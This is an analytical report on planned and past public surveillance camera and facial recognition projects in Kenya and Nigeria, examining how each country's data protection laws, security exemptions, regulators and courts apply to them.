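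The new project would change that by connecting cameras to an upgraded command centre, where officers could compare images with photographs held by the National Registration Bureau, which issues identity cards. Nairobi would get the technology first. The government set a ceiling of KSh25 billion, roughly $190 million, not far below the $219 million that the IDS researchers traced for all of Kenya's earlier spending. Capital FM's *Govt Plans Sh25bn Facial Recognition System to Track Protest “Goons”* (2026) reports that Murkomen estimated the cost at KSh22 billion to KSh25 billion, which the government might spread out through phased financing and partnerships with private companies.

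The stated reasons for the cameras changed within two weeks. On 14 June Murkomen cited pickpocketing, theft and juvenile gangs in central Nairobi, according to Ngugi. Ten days later, on the eve of a protest anniversary, the stated purpose was to identify hired "goons" who loot shops and destroy property during demonstrations, and Capital FM reported that the system would strengthen national security and crowd monitoring. By 26 June the main reason given was to speed up criminal investigations generally. A court judging whether the project is necessary would need to know which of these problems the cameras are meant to address, since a system for catching pickpockets does not obviously need every citizen's photograph.

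### The duty to assess the risks first

The main statute is the *Data Protection Act* (2019), available in consolidated form from Kenya Law, the state's law reporting body. It took effect on 25 November 2019 and applies to public bodies as well as companies. Section 31 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment must describe the processing, its purposes, the risks and the safeguards, and evaluate whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. An honest assessment would therefore address much of the three-part test before processing begins.

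The detailed rules are in *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), also published by Kenya Law. The government drew them up in 2021, and they took effect on 14 January 2022. Regulation 49 lists ten kinds of high-risk processing, and any one of them is enough to require an assessment. Seven fit the six-city project:

- large-scale use of personal data for a new purpose
- processing biometric data
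- processing sensitive data
- linking datasets that came from different sources and serve different purposes
- large-scale processing of personal data
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale
- innovative use of new technology

Ordinary street cameras would need an assessment too if there were enough of them, because the rule on monitoring public areas does not depend on facial recognition. Regulation 6 names facial recognition as a biometric technology. The Act's definition of biometric data mentions fingerprints, DNA, earlobes, retinas and voices but not faces. Since that list only gives examples, an operator would have only a weak argument that faces are excluded.

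The operator must submit the assessment to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, Kenya's data protection authority, 60 days before processing starts. If the assessment shows a high risk, the operator must also consult the Commissioner, who may give advice and recommend changes. These provisions do not expressly allow the Commissioner to refuse permission. Under regulation 52(3), an operator who has heard nothing after 60 days may begin processing, and the assessment counts as approved.

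This rule protects businesses from a slow regulator, but it suits a national camera network badly. The Office would have two months to examine a complicated technical system, and if its staff were too busy or too cautious to reply, the lack of a reply would have the same effect as consent. Unlawful processing would still be unlawful, and the Commissioner can still audit the system under regulation 53 and serve an enforcement notice on anyone who breaks the Act. Publishing the assessment is optional, so people living in view of the cameras might never find out whether one exists or whether anyone at the Office read it.

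Fines are unlikely to deter a project of this size. The Commissioner can impose at most KSh5 million, one five-thousandth of the project's ceiling. Enforcement notices are stronger, because ignoring one without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

### How far the security exemption reaches

Section 51(2) of the Act exempts processing that is "necessary for national security or public interest", but section 51(1) preserves the principles on lawful processing, minimal collection, data quality and security safeguards. An exempt police force would still have to keep its watchlist accurate and protect its servers, but it would not have to write an impact assessment, register with the Commissioner, tell people about the cameras or show them their own data. Section 51(1) does not preserve the ban on reusing data for an incompatible purpose or the duty to delete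 data once the purpose has ended, both of which matter especially for cameras.

Under Regulation 54, data processing counts as national security when a "national security organ" does it to further its mandate. These organs are listed in Article 239(1) of the constitution as the Defence Forces, the National Intelligence Service and the National Police Service. Since the police have a mandate to prevent and detect all crime, by this definition an officer searching for a stolen phone is processing data for national security. Under the Siracusa Principles, the same search would be ordinary law enforcement.

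Kenya's government can argue that its constitution defines national security more broadly than the Siracusa Principles do. Article 238 includes protecting the people's property, peace and prosperity against internal threats. But the same article requires the state to pursue national security within the law and with the utmost respect for human rights, so the government must still show that the cameras are proportionate.

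#### Whether the police need a certificate

Under regulation 54(2), a controller that wants the security exemption "shall apply" to the Cabinet Secretary. If satisfied with the grounds, the Cabinet Secretary issues a certificate of exemption and may revoke it when the grounds no longer apply. The drafters did not state whether this procedure binds the police or only other bodies, such as a telecoms company working for the army.

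The wording suggests that even a body whose work counts as national security must apply if it wants the exemption. The paragraph on certificates opens with "Despite subregulation (1)", and subregulation (1) is the provision that classes the work of security organs as national security. Two other provisions support this reading. Regulation 19(5) requires controllers to set time limits for reviewing data kept for law enforcement, and section 28 of the Act lets controllers collect data indirectly when they need it to prevent or investigate crime. Both rules would have much less effect if everything the police did were already exempt.

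The police can reasonably argue that a certificate is useful evidence of the exemption but not a condition of it. The exemption comes from section 51, which mentions necessity but no certificate, and a minister cannot use regulations to take away what parliament has granted. By the same reasoning, though, a minister cannot use regulations to widen the exemption. Regulation 54 can classify a search as being "for national security", but section 51 requires the processing to be *necessary* for national security, which a court would have to decide on the facts. The better view is that the police must apply for a certificate, and that a judge could still question the exemption after they received one. Kenya's courts do not appear to have settled the matter.

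A certificate would be a weak safeguard in any case. The Act defines the "Cabinet Secretary" who issues it as the minister for information and communications technology, so the interior minister could not exempt the interior ministry's own project, but the two ministers sit in the same cabinet. The Regulations require only "sufficient" grounds. They set no expiry date and do not require the minister to consult the Commissioner or publish the certificate. The Act's right of appeal covers only action by the Commissioner, so an opponent would have to ask the High Court to review a decision that the government may never have disclosed.

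#### ARTICLE 19's objection

The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa objected to draft regulation 46, which became regulation 54, in a memorandum to the technology ministry, *Public Consultation on the Draft Data Protection Regulations, 2021* (2021). It argued that the draft gave security organs a "blanket exemption" when it should have defined security purposes. A better model, it said, was Kenya's Access to Information Act 2016, which lists the kinds of information that the state may withhold on security grounds, whichever body holds them.

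ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa also argued that the change was too large for a regulation, because it altered the substance of the Act and extended Article 239 beyond its purpose. It objected to letting a member of the executive decide alone, without judicial oversight, what counts as processing for national security. It asked the ministry to delete the reference to security organs.

The final Regulations kept the reference but adopted two of ARTICLE 19's other requests: a deadline for answering people who ask to see their data, and a duty to name the controller when seeking consent. The objection about security organs remains strong, and a petitioner could raise the point about ministerial powers in court today. The memorandum did not discuss whether the certificate procedure might restrain the police, perhaps because it treated the exemption as automatic.

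#### The wider exemption for public interest

Section 51 also exempts processing that is necessary for the public interest, which may be more useful to camera operators. Regulation 56 extends this exemption to preventing a serious threat to public safety, locating missing people and "taking appropriate action in relation to suspected unlawful activity". The operator needs no certificate and does not have to be a security organ. A shopkeeper, for example, could rely on the exemption to give the police a recording of a theft.

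This wording is much harder to stretch to cover a network that records everyone, because most passers-by are not suspected of anything and the Act still requires the processing to be necessary. But a police force that failed to obtain a certificate, or did not want to apply for one, would probably try to rely on the wording anyway.

### Applying the rules to the six-city project

The project involves at least three public bodies. The interior ministry is buying the system, the police would use it, and the National Registration Bureau holds the photographs. Only the police are a security organ, so even a valid exemption for them would not automatically cover the ministry or the Bureau. If the ministry decides why and how to process the images, it is a data controller and must either write an impact assessment or apply for its own certificate.

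The Bureau may be among the civil registration bodies that regulation 3 excludes from the 2021 Regulations. If so, regulation 49 would not apply to it directly, but section 31 of the Act still would. The Bureau could also rely on section 51(2)(c), which exempts a disclosure that a written law or court order requires. A court order for one suspect's photograph would clearly qualify. A minister's announcement would not be enough to exempt continuous access to the whole register, which would need a statute that requires it.

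Kenyans gave the Bureau their photographs to get identity cards, which adults need for voting, banking and much else. Sections 25 and 30 of the Act allow further use only in line with the purpose of collection, and regulation 6 requires fresh consent for an incompatible purpose. The regulator's own guidance supports this objection. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Notes on Biometric Data* (2025) give the Bureau as an example of a body that processes fingerprints under a legal duty to issue identity cards. The government could point out that the same example mentions national security and identity fraud, but checking that nobody holds two cards is very different from looking up the name of a person on the street.

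The Act's rules on sensitive data create another difficulty, which may remain even where an exemption applies. Section 45 lists the grounds for processing such data, including biometric data, and does not mention policing. The closest ground is carrying out the controller's "obligations" or exercising its "specific rights". The National Police Service Act 2011 gives officers general duties to prevent and detect crime but does not mention facial recognition. Opponents could therefore argue that the police lack a lawful ground, since under section 51(1) even exempt bodies must comply with the principle of lawful processing. The police would answer that a general duty is still an obligation, and that section 30 separately permits processing for any task of a public authority.

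The preserved principle of minimal collection also matters, and its effect depends on how the police would search the register. Comparing a picture of one robbery suspect with the register after the crime affects the suspect and perhaps a few people with similar faces, while checking every pedestrian as they pass affects everybody. Kamau describes officers comparing recorded images with identity photographs and also verifying identities "in real time", so the government seems to want both kinds of search.

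Murkomen promised to install the cameras only in public places and to keep the system out of homes and hotels. This promise does not answer the main objection, because the right to privacy also applies in public places.

On 24 June Murkomen said that procurement was in its final stages and that deployment would follow within three to six months, between late September and late December. The assessment would be due sixty days earlier, between late July and late October. But two days later Kamau said that procurement would take another two months and that Nairobi would get its cameras within six months of the start of procurement. On either account, an assessment for a December launch should have reached the Commissioner by October, unless the exemption applied.

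### Nairobi County's separate cameras

On 26 July 2026, Governor Sakaja Johnson announced that Nairobi's county government would have its own citywide camera system, connected to a new traffic management centre at City Cabanas on Mombasa Road. Staff there would coordinate AI-driven surveillance, police monitoring and automated traffic enforcement, according to Kamau's *Nairobi To Get Citywide CCTV, New Police Unit* (2026). The county would also connect cameras owned by private businesses and institutions.

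A county is not one of the security organs in Article 239, so regulation 54 does not class its work as national security. The county could apply for a certificate, but it would have to persuade the minister that traffic management protects national security. The table compares the county's duties with those of the police, assuming the police are exempt.

| Duty | Police, if exempt | Nairobi County, without an exemption |
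|---|---|---|
| Write an impact assessment | No | Yes |
| Register with the Commissioner | No | Yes |
| Tell people about the collection | No | Yes, as far as practicable |
| Keep to the original purpose | Probably not | Yes |
| Delete data when no longer needed | Probably not | Yes |
| Have a lawful basis | Yes | Yes |
| Collect no more than necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Keep data accurate and secure | Yes | Yes |

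The difference may be smaller in practice because the county plans to work with the national police. Johnson said that 2,500 officers from the county inspectorate and the national police would train for a new Nairobi Metropolitan Police Unit, under a cooperation agreement with the national government. allAfrica's *Nairobi Metropolitan Police Unit to Adopt NYPD-Style Tech and Data Policing Model* (2026) reports that Murkomen had already said technology and data would be the unit's backbone. If police officers use the county's command centre, the county may argue that the whole system serves a security organ.

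Under the Act, bodies that jointly decide why and how to process data are each controllers, so the county would keep its own duties even if the police were exempt from theirs. Regulation 21 requires an agreement before controllers begin to share data routinely, and a written request must state the purpose, how long the recipient will keep the data and how it will protect them. The agreement between the county and the police would therefore be important for establishing who is responsible for a recording.

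Murkomen said the national system would not extend to hotels, but a hotel that joined the county's scheme could send footage from its own cameras to City Cabanas. Each business that joined would need a lawful basis for sharing its footage. A business that had told customers the cameras were there to protect the premises might find it hard to justify a permanent live feed to the authorities, even if it could lawfully hand over a recording of a particular crime.

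Section 35 of the Act would apply to automated traffic enforcement. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects that is based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises the decision and protects their interests. If software read a number plate and issued a fine without human review, the county would have to notify the driver in writing, and the driver could ask for a person to make a new decision. Few other parts of Kenyan law give someone caught by a camera such a simple and specific remedy.

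### What the regulator has done

The Commissioner has fairly strong powers on paper. The Office can investigate on its own initiative, inspect public bodies, demand documents and enter premises with a court warrant. It must conclude complaints within 90 days. Parliament approves the President's nominee for Commissioner, who serves a single six-year term and so does not need to win reappointment. The first Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office in November 2020, so Kassait's term was due to end in November 2026, close to the planned launch of the cameras.

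The Office has used some of these powers on private operators. Separate 2021 regulations require anyone who runs security cameras to prevent crime to register with the Office, even if the business is small enough to be otherwise exempt. In September 2023 the Office fined a Nairobi nightclub KSh1.85 million for posting a customer's picture on social media without consent, and a school KSh4.55 million for publishing pupils' pictures without their parents' permission. These cases show that the Office regards an image of a recognisable person as personal data and will punish its misuse. Both, however, concerned the publication of images by small private bodies.

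There is no comparable known decision against a police camera network. Ngugi wrote in June 2026 that state surveillance on this scale had not been tested under the data protection framework, and that the Office still had little capacity to enforce the law. Ngugi also listed questions the government had not answered, including who would hold the footage, for how long, and whether foreign governments or private companies could receive it. The Commissioner could put these questions to the ministry without waiting for a complaint.

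The Office's guidance is stricter than its record of enforcement. Its 2025 biometric guidance applies to the public and private sectors and requires an impact assessment at least 60 days before any biometric processing. It describes how facial recognition could identify people in public without their knowledge and track their movements and companions. Operators must keep false matches within reasonable limits for the size of the population monitored, which is a demanding standard in a city of several million people.

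The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner went further than the Act's general rules on lawful grounds. It named consent, contract and legal obligation as the usual grounds for processing biometric data, with legitimate interests only as a supporting ground. It did not include the performance of a public task, the ground a police force would most naturally use. The omission may not have been deliberate, since many of the examples concern employers, banks, insurers and schools. Read literally, though, the list means that the police need a law that obliges them to use facial recognition.

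The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated July, a month after Murkomen's announcement. It gives public bodies more latitude, because they can rely on public interest and official authority as grounds for using AI. But they must still carry out impact assessments and be open about what they do, and sensitive data require explicit consent or another specific legal basis. The guidance lists criminal justice as an example of high-risk AI.

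Its advice on procurement is particularly relevant because the government was then choosing a supplier. Buyers should write privacy requirements into the tender and reject any system that cannot be shown to comply with the Act. Before deployment, they should test the system's accuracy on a representative sample of the population it will be used on and compare results across demographic groups. Afterwards, they should keep logs, monitor errors and review the impact assessment whenever the system changes materially. A ministry that followed this advice would address many of the concerns about Kenya's cameras, but the guidance does not have the force of the Act, and an exempt body could ignore most of it.

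### The Huduma Namba ruling

The High Court has shown that section 31 can stop a government project. In 2019 the state collected fingerprints and photographs from more than 30 million people for Huduma Namba, a single identity register. In January 2020 three judges allowed the register to go ahead if the government first created a proper legal framework, but barred it from collecting DNA and GPS locations. The government began issuing cards later that year without an impact assessment. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law organisation, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai challenged the rollout.

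On 14 October 2021 Judge Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered the government to first carry out an assessment under section 31. The government had argued that the Act did not apply because it had collected the data before the Act took effect. Ngaah rejected this argument, reasoning that the Act gave effect to a constitutional right to privacy, which the state already had to respect.

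The ruling helps opponents of the new cameras. It confirms that the duty to assess binds the government and that a court will halt a project when the government ignores that duty. It also weakens any claim that the Safaricom network falls outside the Act because of its age, especially once the police connect its cameras to new software. The two projects are also similar, since both depend on a national store of citizens' biometric data.

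But the outcome did not depend on the security exemption. The judge ruled three months before regulation 54 took effect, and the bodies that ran the register were civilian. In a case about cameras, the police would probably rely on the exemption from the start. Opponents might do better to challenge the ministry and the Bureau, which cannot claim to be security organs, and to contest the link between the register and the cameras.

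In May 2025 the court again applied the impact assessment requirement to biometric data, this time against a private project. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency venture, had given Kenyans tokens in exchange for scans of their irises and faces. Judge Roselyne Aburili found that it had not obtained valid consent or carried out an adequate impact assessment, and ordered it to delete the data under the Commissioner's supervision. This case did not involve the security exemption either.

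### Developments since June 2026

By early December 2026, no signed contract, impact assessment, certificate of exemption, court case or working camera had been widely reported for the six-city project. Some of these may exist unreported, since Kenyan law does not require the government to publish an assessment or a certificate, and the press can easily miss a court filing. The upper end of Murkomen's timetable had not quite passed, so the project may also just be late.

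The police have also introduced a different biometric system. In November 2026 they extended it to Mombasa, bringing the number of locations to 52, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: NPS Targets Faster Suspect Identification* (2026). Detectives use it to compare suspects' fingerprints with the national criminal database and to digitise old paper records. The police call the system "multi-biometric", which suggests it could handle other kinds of data, but the reported uses concern fingerprints.

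This system may make the identity register unnecessary for the camera project. A criminal database lists people the police already had some reason to record, while the register covers nearly every adult. If the police added photographs to the criminal database, they could look for known suspects without searching everyone else's identity records. To justify using the register, the government would have to explain, preferably in an impact assessment, why the narrower list would not be enough.

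## Nigeria: the largest spending and a partial exemption

Nigeria has the highest spending on the IDS researchers' list, at $470 million, but that sum matches the price of a 2010 police communications contract whose cameras broke down years ago. Nigeria's 2023 data protection law exempts the police from several duties, including the impact assessment, whenever they process personal data to fight crime. Nigerian police therefore don't need to argue, as Kenya's might, that catching a thief protects national security. The exemption is only partial, because the law's basic principles still apply to them.

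### The 2010 contract

On 7 August 2010 the federal government signed a $470 million contract with the Chinese company ZTE for the National Public Security Communication System. In December the state-owned China Eximbank agreed to lend $399.5 million, 85 per cent of the price, and Nigeria committed to paying the rest. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $399.5 preferential buyer's credit* gives the loan terms as 20 years at 2.5 per cent interest, with a seven-year grace period.

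Nigerian politicians and newspapers often put the cost at $460 million. allAfrica's *Nigeria: Reps Begin Probe of Failed $460m Abuja CCTV Project* (2025) describes this amount as part of a $600 million credit with a ten-year grace period. AidData's account is more reliable because it uses figures from Nigeria's Debt Management Office.

The system had five parts:

- a national radio telephone network with 675 base stations and capacity for 1.5 million lines
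- about 2,000 solar-powered cameras in Abuja and Lagos
- video conferencing between police headquarters and commands across the country
- databases for police work
- an emergency call service on the numbers 911 and 912

Nigeria Communications Week's *Reps Insist on ZTE Probe over $470m CCTV Contract* reports that the contract included 1,000 cameras for each of two cities, along with 37 switch rooms, 37 "e-police" systems and 37 emergency response systems. Nigeria has 36 states and a capital territory, so the equipment other than the cameras was apparently meant for the whole country.

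### How much of the money bought AI

According to the IDS report, as quoted in Tech Digest, Nigeria spent over $470 million on "AI-enabled facial recognition" and number plate recognition. But Onyeagoro puts the 2010 system at the centre of this spending and also gives its price as $470 million. If both figures refer to the same money, the IDS description is wrong for most of it, because four of the system's five parts were not cameras. AidData's detailed description of the cameras mentions neither facial nor number plate recognition.

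There is no public breakdown of the price across the five parts, but a rough calculation suggests that the cameras' share was small. If each camera cost $20,000, including the pole, solar panel and installation, 2,000 cameras would have cost $40 million, or less than 9 per cent of the contract. Control rooms and recording equipment would have added to this, but the cameras are unlikely to account for most of the price because the contract also paid for a national telephone network.

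The IDS count of about 10,000 smart cameras does not match the contract either. Ijeoma (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa in $2.1 Billion AI surveillance spending*, treats these cameras as part of the 2010 system, which had only a fifth as many. The count does match the 10,000 facial recognition cameras that Onyeagoro reports for a 2019 state government expansion in Lagos. The researchers may have divided the price of one system by the number of cameras in another, which would make the figure of $47,000 per Nigerian camera meaningless.

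Biometric Update reported that an earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies, from 2023, put Nigeria's spending on cameras in public places at $350 million or more, out of $2.7 billion for all surveillance equipment. In its press release for that study, the institute said Huawei and ZTE supplied Lagos and Abuja with cameras that had facial and number plate recognition. This may be true of later systems, but it does not show that the 2010 contract paid for such software.

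The evidence indicates that Nigeria committed $470 million to police communications, including some ordinary cameras, but nobody has shown how much it spent on AI. Excluding the $470 million would lower the traceable total for the 11 countries by about a quarter. Nigeria's spending on AI surveillance could still be large, because these accounts omit purchases by its states.

### What became of the cameras

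ZTE finished the work in 2012, according to AidData, but the network then lay idle for years because it was expensive to run. Onyeagoro reports that several systems were already offline or in disrepair by 2013. The News Agency of Nigeria later found that almost all of the camera equipment had been removed or destroyed in motor accidents. By February 2016, the project had "come to next to nothing", according to Fortune (2016). In 2018, the government announced a plan to revive it.

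The House of Representatives, the lower chamber of parliament, has investigated the project repeatedly. It first examined the award of the contract in 2011. After attacks in Abuja, it gave its committees two weeks to find out why the cameras had failed to detect crimes, according to ICIR's *Reps Probe Failure Of $470 Million CCTV Project*. Another bombing led to a new inquiry in October 2015, as Channels Television (2015) reported. TheCable's *Again, Reps to probe $470m CCTV contract* reports that no action had been taken on the previous panel's report. Ahmed Yerima, who chaired the new committee, blamed unnamed "forces" for keeping that report from the public.

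Yerima's committee accused ZTE of abandoning the project after collecting $100 million in advance. Nigeria Communications Week reports that the committee equated this sum with about 20 per cent of a N6.08 trillion national budget. The true share was well under 1 per cent, so the committee's figures need to be treated with caution. News Express' *$470 million CCTV Camera Project* (2016) reports that ZTE's managing director, Hao Fuqiang, welcomed the inquiry and expected the company to "come out clean".

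The courts have also heard cases about public spending on the cameras. AidData records that in 2014 the Federal High Court ordered the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, the anti-corruption agency, to investigate the award of the contract. In 2019 the court allowed the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project, a campaign group, to pursue the question of how the government had used the loan. In May 2023 the court ordered the government to disclose what it had paid the contractors. None of these cases decided whether the cameras were compatible with the right to privacy.

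The House opened a further inquiry in late 2025 after a member complained that Nigeria was "paying heavily for a non-functional contract" (allAfrica, *Nigeria: Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan*, 2025). At a hearing on 14 April 2026, ZTE's representative, Irene Momoh, could not confirm whether the system still worked. She said that ZTE had maintained it for six months before handing it over, and that the government had then failed to fund it (ChapiOdekina, *Reps halt payments to ZTE over $460m CCTV project*, 2026).

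Lawmakers also disputed where the equipment was. Momoh said ZTE had installed cameras only in Abuja and Lagos, but police ministry records listed installations in Edo State, and members could find none there or in Ekiti State. Part of this disagreement may come from treating the whole contract as a camera project. The records could refer to radio or police database equipment, which the contract required far beyond the two cities. ZTE's full inventory, which the committee demanded, would help settle this.

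The committee ordered the Central Bank to suspend further payments to ZTE. A bank official said ZTE had been due to receive $15.37 million under the loan repayment arrangement as of March 2026. That amount equals one of the 26 equal half-yearly instalments on the $399.5 million loan, and the $92.19 million of principal Nigeria had repaid by the end of 2020 equals six. The money was therefore almost certainly due to China Eximbank, which had already paid out the whole loan. Stopping the payment would put Nigeria in default without costing ZTE anything. If Nigeria has kept to the schedule, it still owed about $138 million after the March payment, for cameras that have been out of use for most of the life of the loan.

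### Newer systems in the states and the armed forces

Lagos State began its own safe city programme in 2016 with about 13,000 cameras. The 2019 expansion would bring the total to about 23,000, more than twice the IDS count for all of Nigeria. Some may be ordinary cameras that the researchers did not count as "smart", others may have stopped working, and the state may have installed fewer than it announced. Onyeagoro names no source for the numbers. Oyo State has a separate programme with equipment from Huawei and Hikvision, but Onyeagoro does not give the cost of that programme or of the Lagos cameras.

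The federal government is also looking beyond Chinese suppliers. On 19 March 2026, a week after the IDS report came out, the Ministry of Defence signed a $190 million memorandum of understanding with MARSS Group, a British defence technology company, for a national security network that uses AI. Ijeoma describes it as a command and intelligence system to be built over several years. A memorandum usually comes before a binding contract, so the sum is not yet evidence of spending. It is unclear how much the network would be used to monitor public streets.

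### The exemption for crime and national security

Nigeria had no general data protection rules when it signed the ZTE contract. It introduced a regulation in 2019, and President Bola Tinubu signed the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* on 12 June 2023. The Act applies to public bodies and created the Nigeria Data Protection Commission to enforce it. Its definition of biometric data expressly includes facial images that software has processed to identify someone.

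Section 3(2) exempts several kinds of processing from most of the duties in Part V of the Act, which contains the main rules for data controllers. The exemption applies when a "competent authority" processes data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime "in accordance with any applicable law". It also applies when such an authority processes data "as is necessary for national security".

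The crime exemption is easier to use because it lacks the word "necessary". Police who watch a street for bombers and pickpockets can rely on it to avoid the duties in Part V without mentioning national security. The security justification that the IDS researchers criticised may still help a Nigerian government win support for cameras.

The definition of "competent authority" covers the federal government, any state government, any public agency with executive or investigative functions, and even foreign governments. Lagos State could therefore claim the crime exemption for its own cameras, but a shopping centre or private housing estate could not. Unlike Lagos State, Nairobi County could not exempt its cameras under Kenya's exemption for security organs.

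The reference to "applicable law" may narrow the exemption. The Act defines the term as any law enacted by the National Assembly or a state legislature. Opponents of a camera network could argue that the police need a statute authorising the cameras. The police would answer that the Police Act 2020 already gives them a general duty to prevent and detect crime, and that using cameras for this purpose breaks no law.

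| Section | Duty or right | Does it apply to police cameras used against crime? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Fair and transparent processing, limited purposes, minimum data, limited storage, accuracy, security | Yes |
| 25 | A lawful basis | Yes |
| 27 | Telling people about the collection | No |
| 28 | An impact assessment | No |
| 29 | A written agreement with contractors | No |
| 30 | Special grounds for using biometric and other sensitive data | No |
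| 32 | A data protection officer, for major controllers | Yes |
| 34, 36, 37 | Access, correction, erasure, objection and human review of automated decisions | Yes |
| 39, 40 | Data security and notice of breaches | Yes |

For facial recognition, the exemption's most serious effect is the loss of section 30. Without the exemption, the police would probably have to show that their use of biometric data served a substantial public interest under a law that was proportionate and contained specific safeguards, a standard close to the three-part test. The loss of section 29 also matters, because the police need not sign a data protection agreement with the foreign companies that often maintain the equipment.

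Section 24 makes up for some of this. It prohibits using data for an incompatible purpose or keeping them longer than necessary, two limits that probably do not apply to exempt bodies in Kenya. Section 25 also restores a necessity requirement to the crime exemption, because without consent the police must show that the processing is necessary, most plausibly for a public task. But they do not have to assess that necessity in writing before they switch on the cameras.

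The drafting leaves room to argue that the exemption reaches beyond Part V. Section 3(2) preserves sections 24, 25, 32 and 40, but section 40 is in Part VII, so an exemption from Part V alone could not have affected it. The police could argue that parliament would not have preserved section 40 by name unless it meant the exemption to cover more than Part V. The stronger reading is the literal one, under which the exemption lifts only "the obligations under Part V" and people keep their rights under Part VI.

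Taken literally, this means section 34 gives people a right to know whether a controller holds data about them, with no exception for police investigations. A suspect could ask whether their face was on a police watchlist. A court would probably find a way to protect an investigation, but the police would have to explain their refusal.

### Cameras in the 2025 directive

Section 28 of the Act requires an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, but it does not mention cameras. Article 28 of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025*, dated 20 March 2025, requires anyone who deploys surveillance cameras in places open to the public to file an assessment with the Commission before processing begins. The article sets no minimum number of cameras.

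Operators of older systems had six months from the directive's issue, until about 20 September 2025, to carry out an assessment. This rule applies to the Lagos programme except where an exemption covers it. It is not publicly known whether the state filed an assessment, and Article 28 does not require publication.

The Commission cannot use the directive to demand an assessment of cameras that the police use only to fight crime. Article 28 of the directive, read alone, would also cover the police, but Article 3 gives the Act priority over the directive. Under Article 5, section 3 of the Act still lifts most of the requirements in Part V, including section 28.

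Cameras with several uses may be only partly exempt, because section 3(2) exempts processing for a particular purpose rather than everything a police force or its equipment does. If Lagos used the same cameras to catch robbers and to plan bus routes, it would need an assessment for the route planning. Traffic enforcement is harder to classify, since many driving violations are also criminal offences. A government that advertises its cameras as a tool of modern city management will find it harder to claim later that they serve only to fight crime.

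The directive supports the narrow reading of the exemption. Article 5 confirms that people keep their Part VI rights under the exemption, and requires the Commission to consider necessity, proportionality and whether people can complain when it assesses exempt processing. If no law sets a storage period, Article 49 requires controllers to delete data within six months of achieving their purpose, unless they need the data for a legal claim or due diligence. The police could weaken this limit by defining their purpose as the permanent prevention of crime.

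Article 43 requires an impact assessment for AI that checks for unequal results between groups. An obvious example would be facial recognition that misidentified some groups of Nigerians more often than others. Operators must consider testing the system in a low-risk setting and must abandon it if they cannot reduce the danger to privacy. The exemption probably frees the police from the assessment, but the fairness principle in section 24 still gives them a reason to test.

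Article 25 of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's directive could cause the police more trouble. Section 25 of the Act allows processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority, but the directive limits the public interest ground to emergencies, "clear and present danger to public safety" and cases of severe poverty. A permanent camera network could hardly meet this standard on every street, every day. The police would reply that the Act is broader and takes priority over the directive, and they would probably be right.

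### What the constitution requires

Section 37 of the 1999 Constitution guarantees "the privacy of citizens, their homes, correspondence, telephone conversations and telegraphic communications". Section 45 allows a law to limit this right if the law is "reasonably justifiable in a democratic society" and serves defence, public safety, public order, public morality, public health, or the protection of other people's rights and freedoms. Defence and public safety cover most of what a government would mean by national security, which is not listed by name.

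Section 45 protects laws, and a contract with ZTE or a governor's announcement is not a law. A government relying on section 45 must therefore first identify a statute that permits the surveillance, probably again the Police Act's general duties. A judge would then have to decide whether such a general provision can justify recording everyone who uses a street. The Commission takes a strict view in its directive. Under Article 23, neither the Act nor any other law authorises processing that fails to comply with sections 37 and 45.

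Two Court of Appeal decisions make it harder for the government to argue that section 37 protects homes and messages but not people in public places. In *Emerging Markets Telecommunications Services v. Eneye*, cited in *Your CCTV's Gaze Must End At The Boundary* (Essien, 2025), the court treated the unauthorised use or disclosure of personal data as a violation of constitutional privacy. In a case against the National Identity Management Commission, the court held that section 37 extends to personal data generally. That would include recognisable faces on police recordings, even when the camera is in a public place.

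The courts have also deferred to the state when it invokes security. In 2007 the Supreme Court refused bail to Mujahid Dokubo-Asari, a militia leader from the Niger Delta, reasoning that a threat to national security can take priority over the rights of those responsible for it. Because the decision concerned one man facing a serious criminal charge, it is a weak precedent for monitoring millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

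### Why the interception rules do not cover cameras

Nigeria regulates communications surveillance in more detail than street surveillance. The Cybercrimes Act 2015, amended in 2024, mainly punishes offences such as hacking, and section 39 lets a judge order a service provider to intercept electronic communications for a criminal investigation. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria* notes that the Act also requires financial institutions to retain and protect data.

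The telecoms regulator issued the Lawful Interception of Communications Regulations 2019, which normally require security agencies to get a judge's warrant before they listen to calls or read messages. In some emergencies the agencies may start without one, but they must apply to a judge within 48 hours.

Neither set of rules applies to an officer who watches a street through a police camera, because the police are receiving their own transmission rather than intercepting someone else's. An agency may therefore need a judge's permission to read one suspect's messages but not to record every face at a bus station. The rules would apply if the police also wanted to listen to the suspect's calls, or if an outsider broke into the camera feed.

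### The record of the regulator and the courts

The Commission has the power to examine a police camera network. It can open an investigation without a complaint, demand documents and order a controller to stop processing. Section 3(4) also lets it issue guidance on exempt processing that it considers likely to violate section 24 or 25, so it could advise the police on their cameras without first disputing the exemption.

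The Commission's independence is limited. A law enforcement agency has a seat on its governing council, and the Commission must follow any general policy directives from the minister for communications. To search premises, it needs a judge's warrant and must bring a law enforcement officer, which could complicate a search of a police command centre. The maximum penalty for a major controller is N10 million (less than $10,000) or 2 per cent of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. The revenue-based maximum can be a heavy fine for a bank but means little for a police force. However, ignoring a compliance order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison.

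The Commission's best-known penalties have been against companies, including Fidelity Bank in 2024 and the pay television company MultiChoice in 2025. As of early December 2026, there was no widely reported investigation, audit or advice from the Commission about a police or state government camera system. It may have given advice privately, since section 3(4) does not require it to publish guidance. Essien attributes the weak enforcement of Nigeria's privacy rules to shortages of money, staff and technical skill, and adds that many people do not know they can complain.

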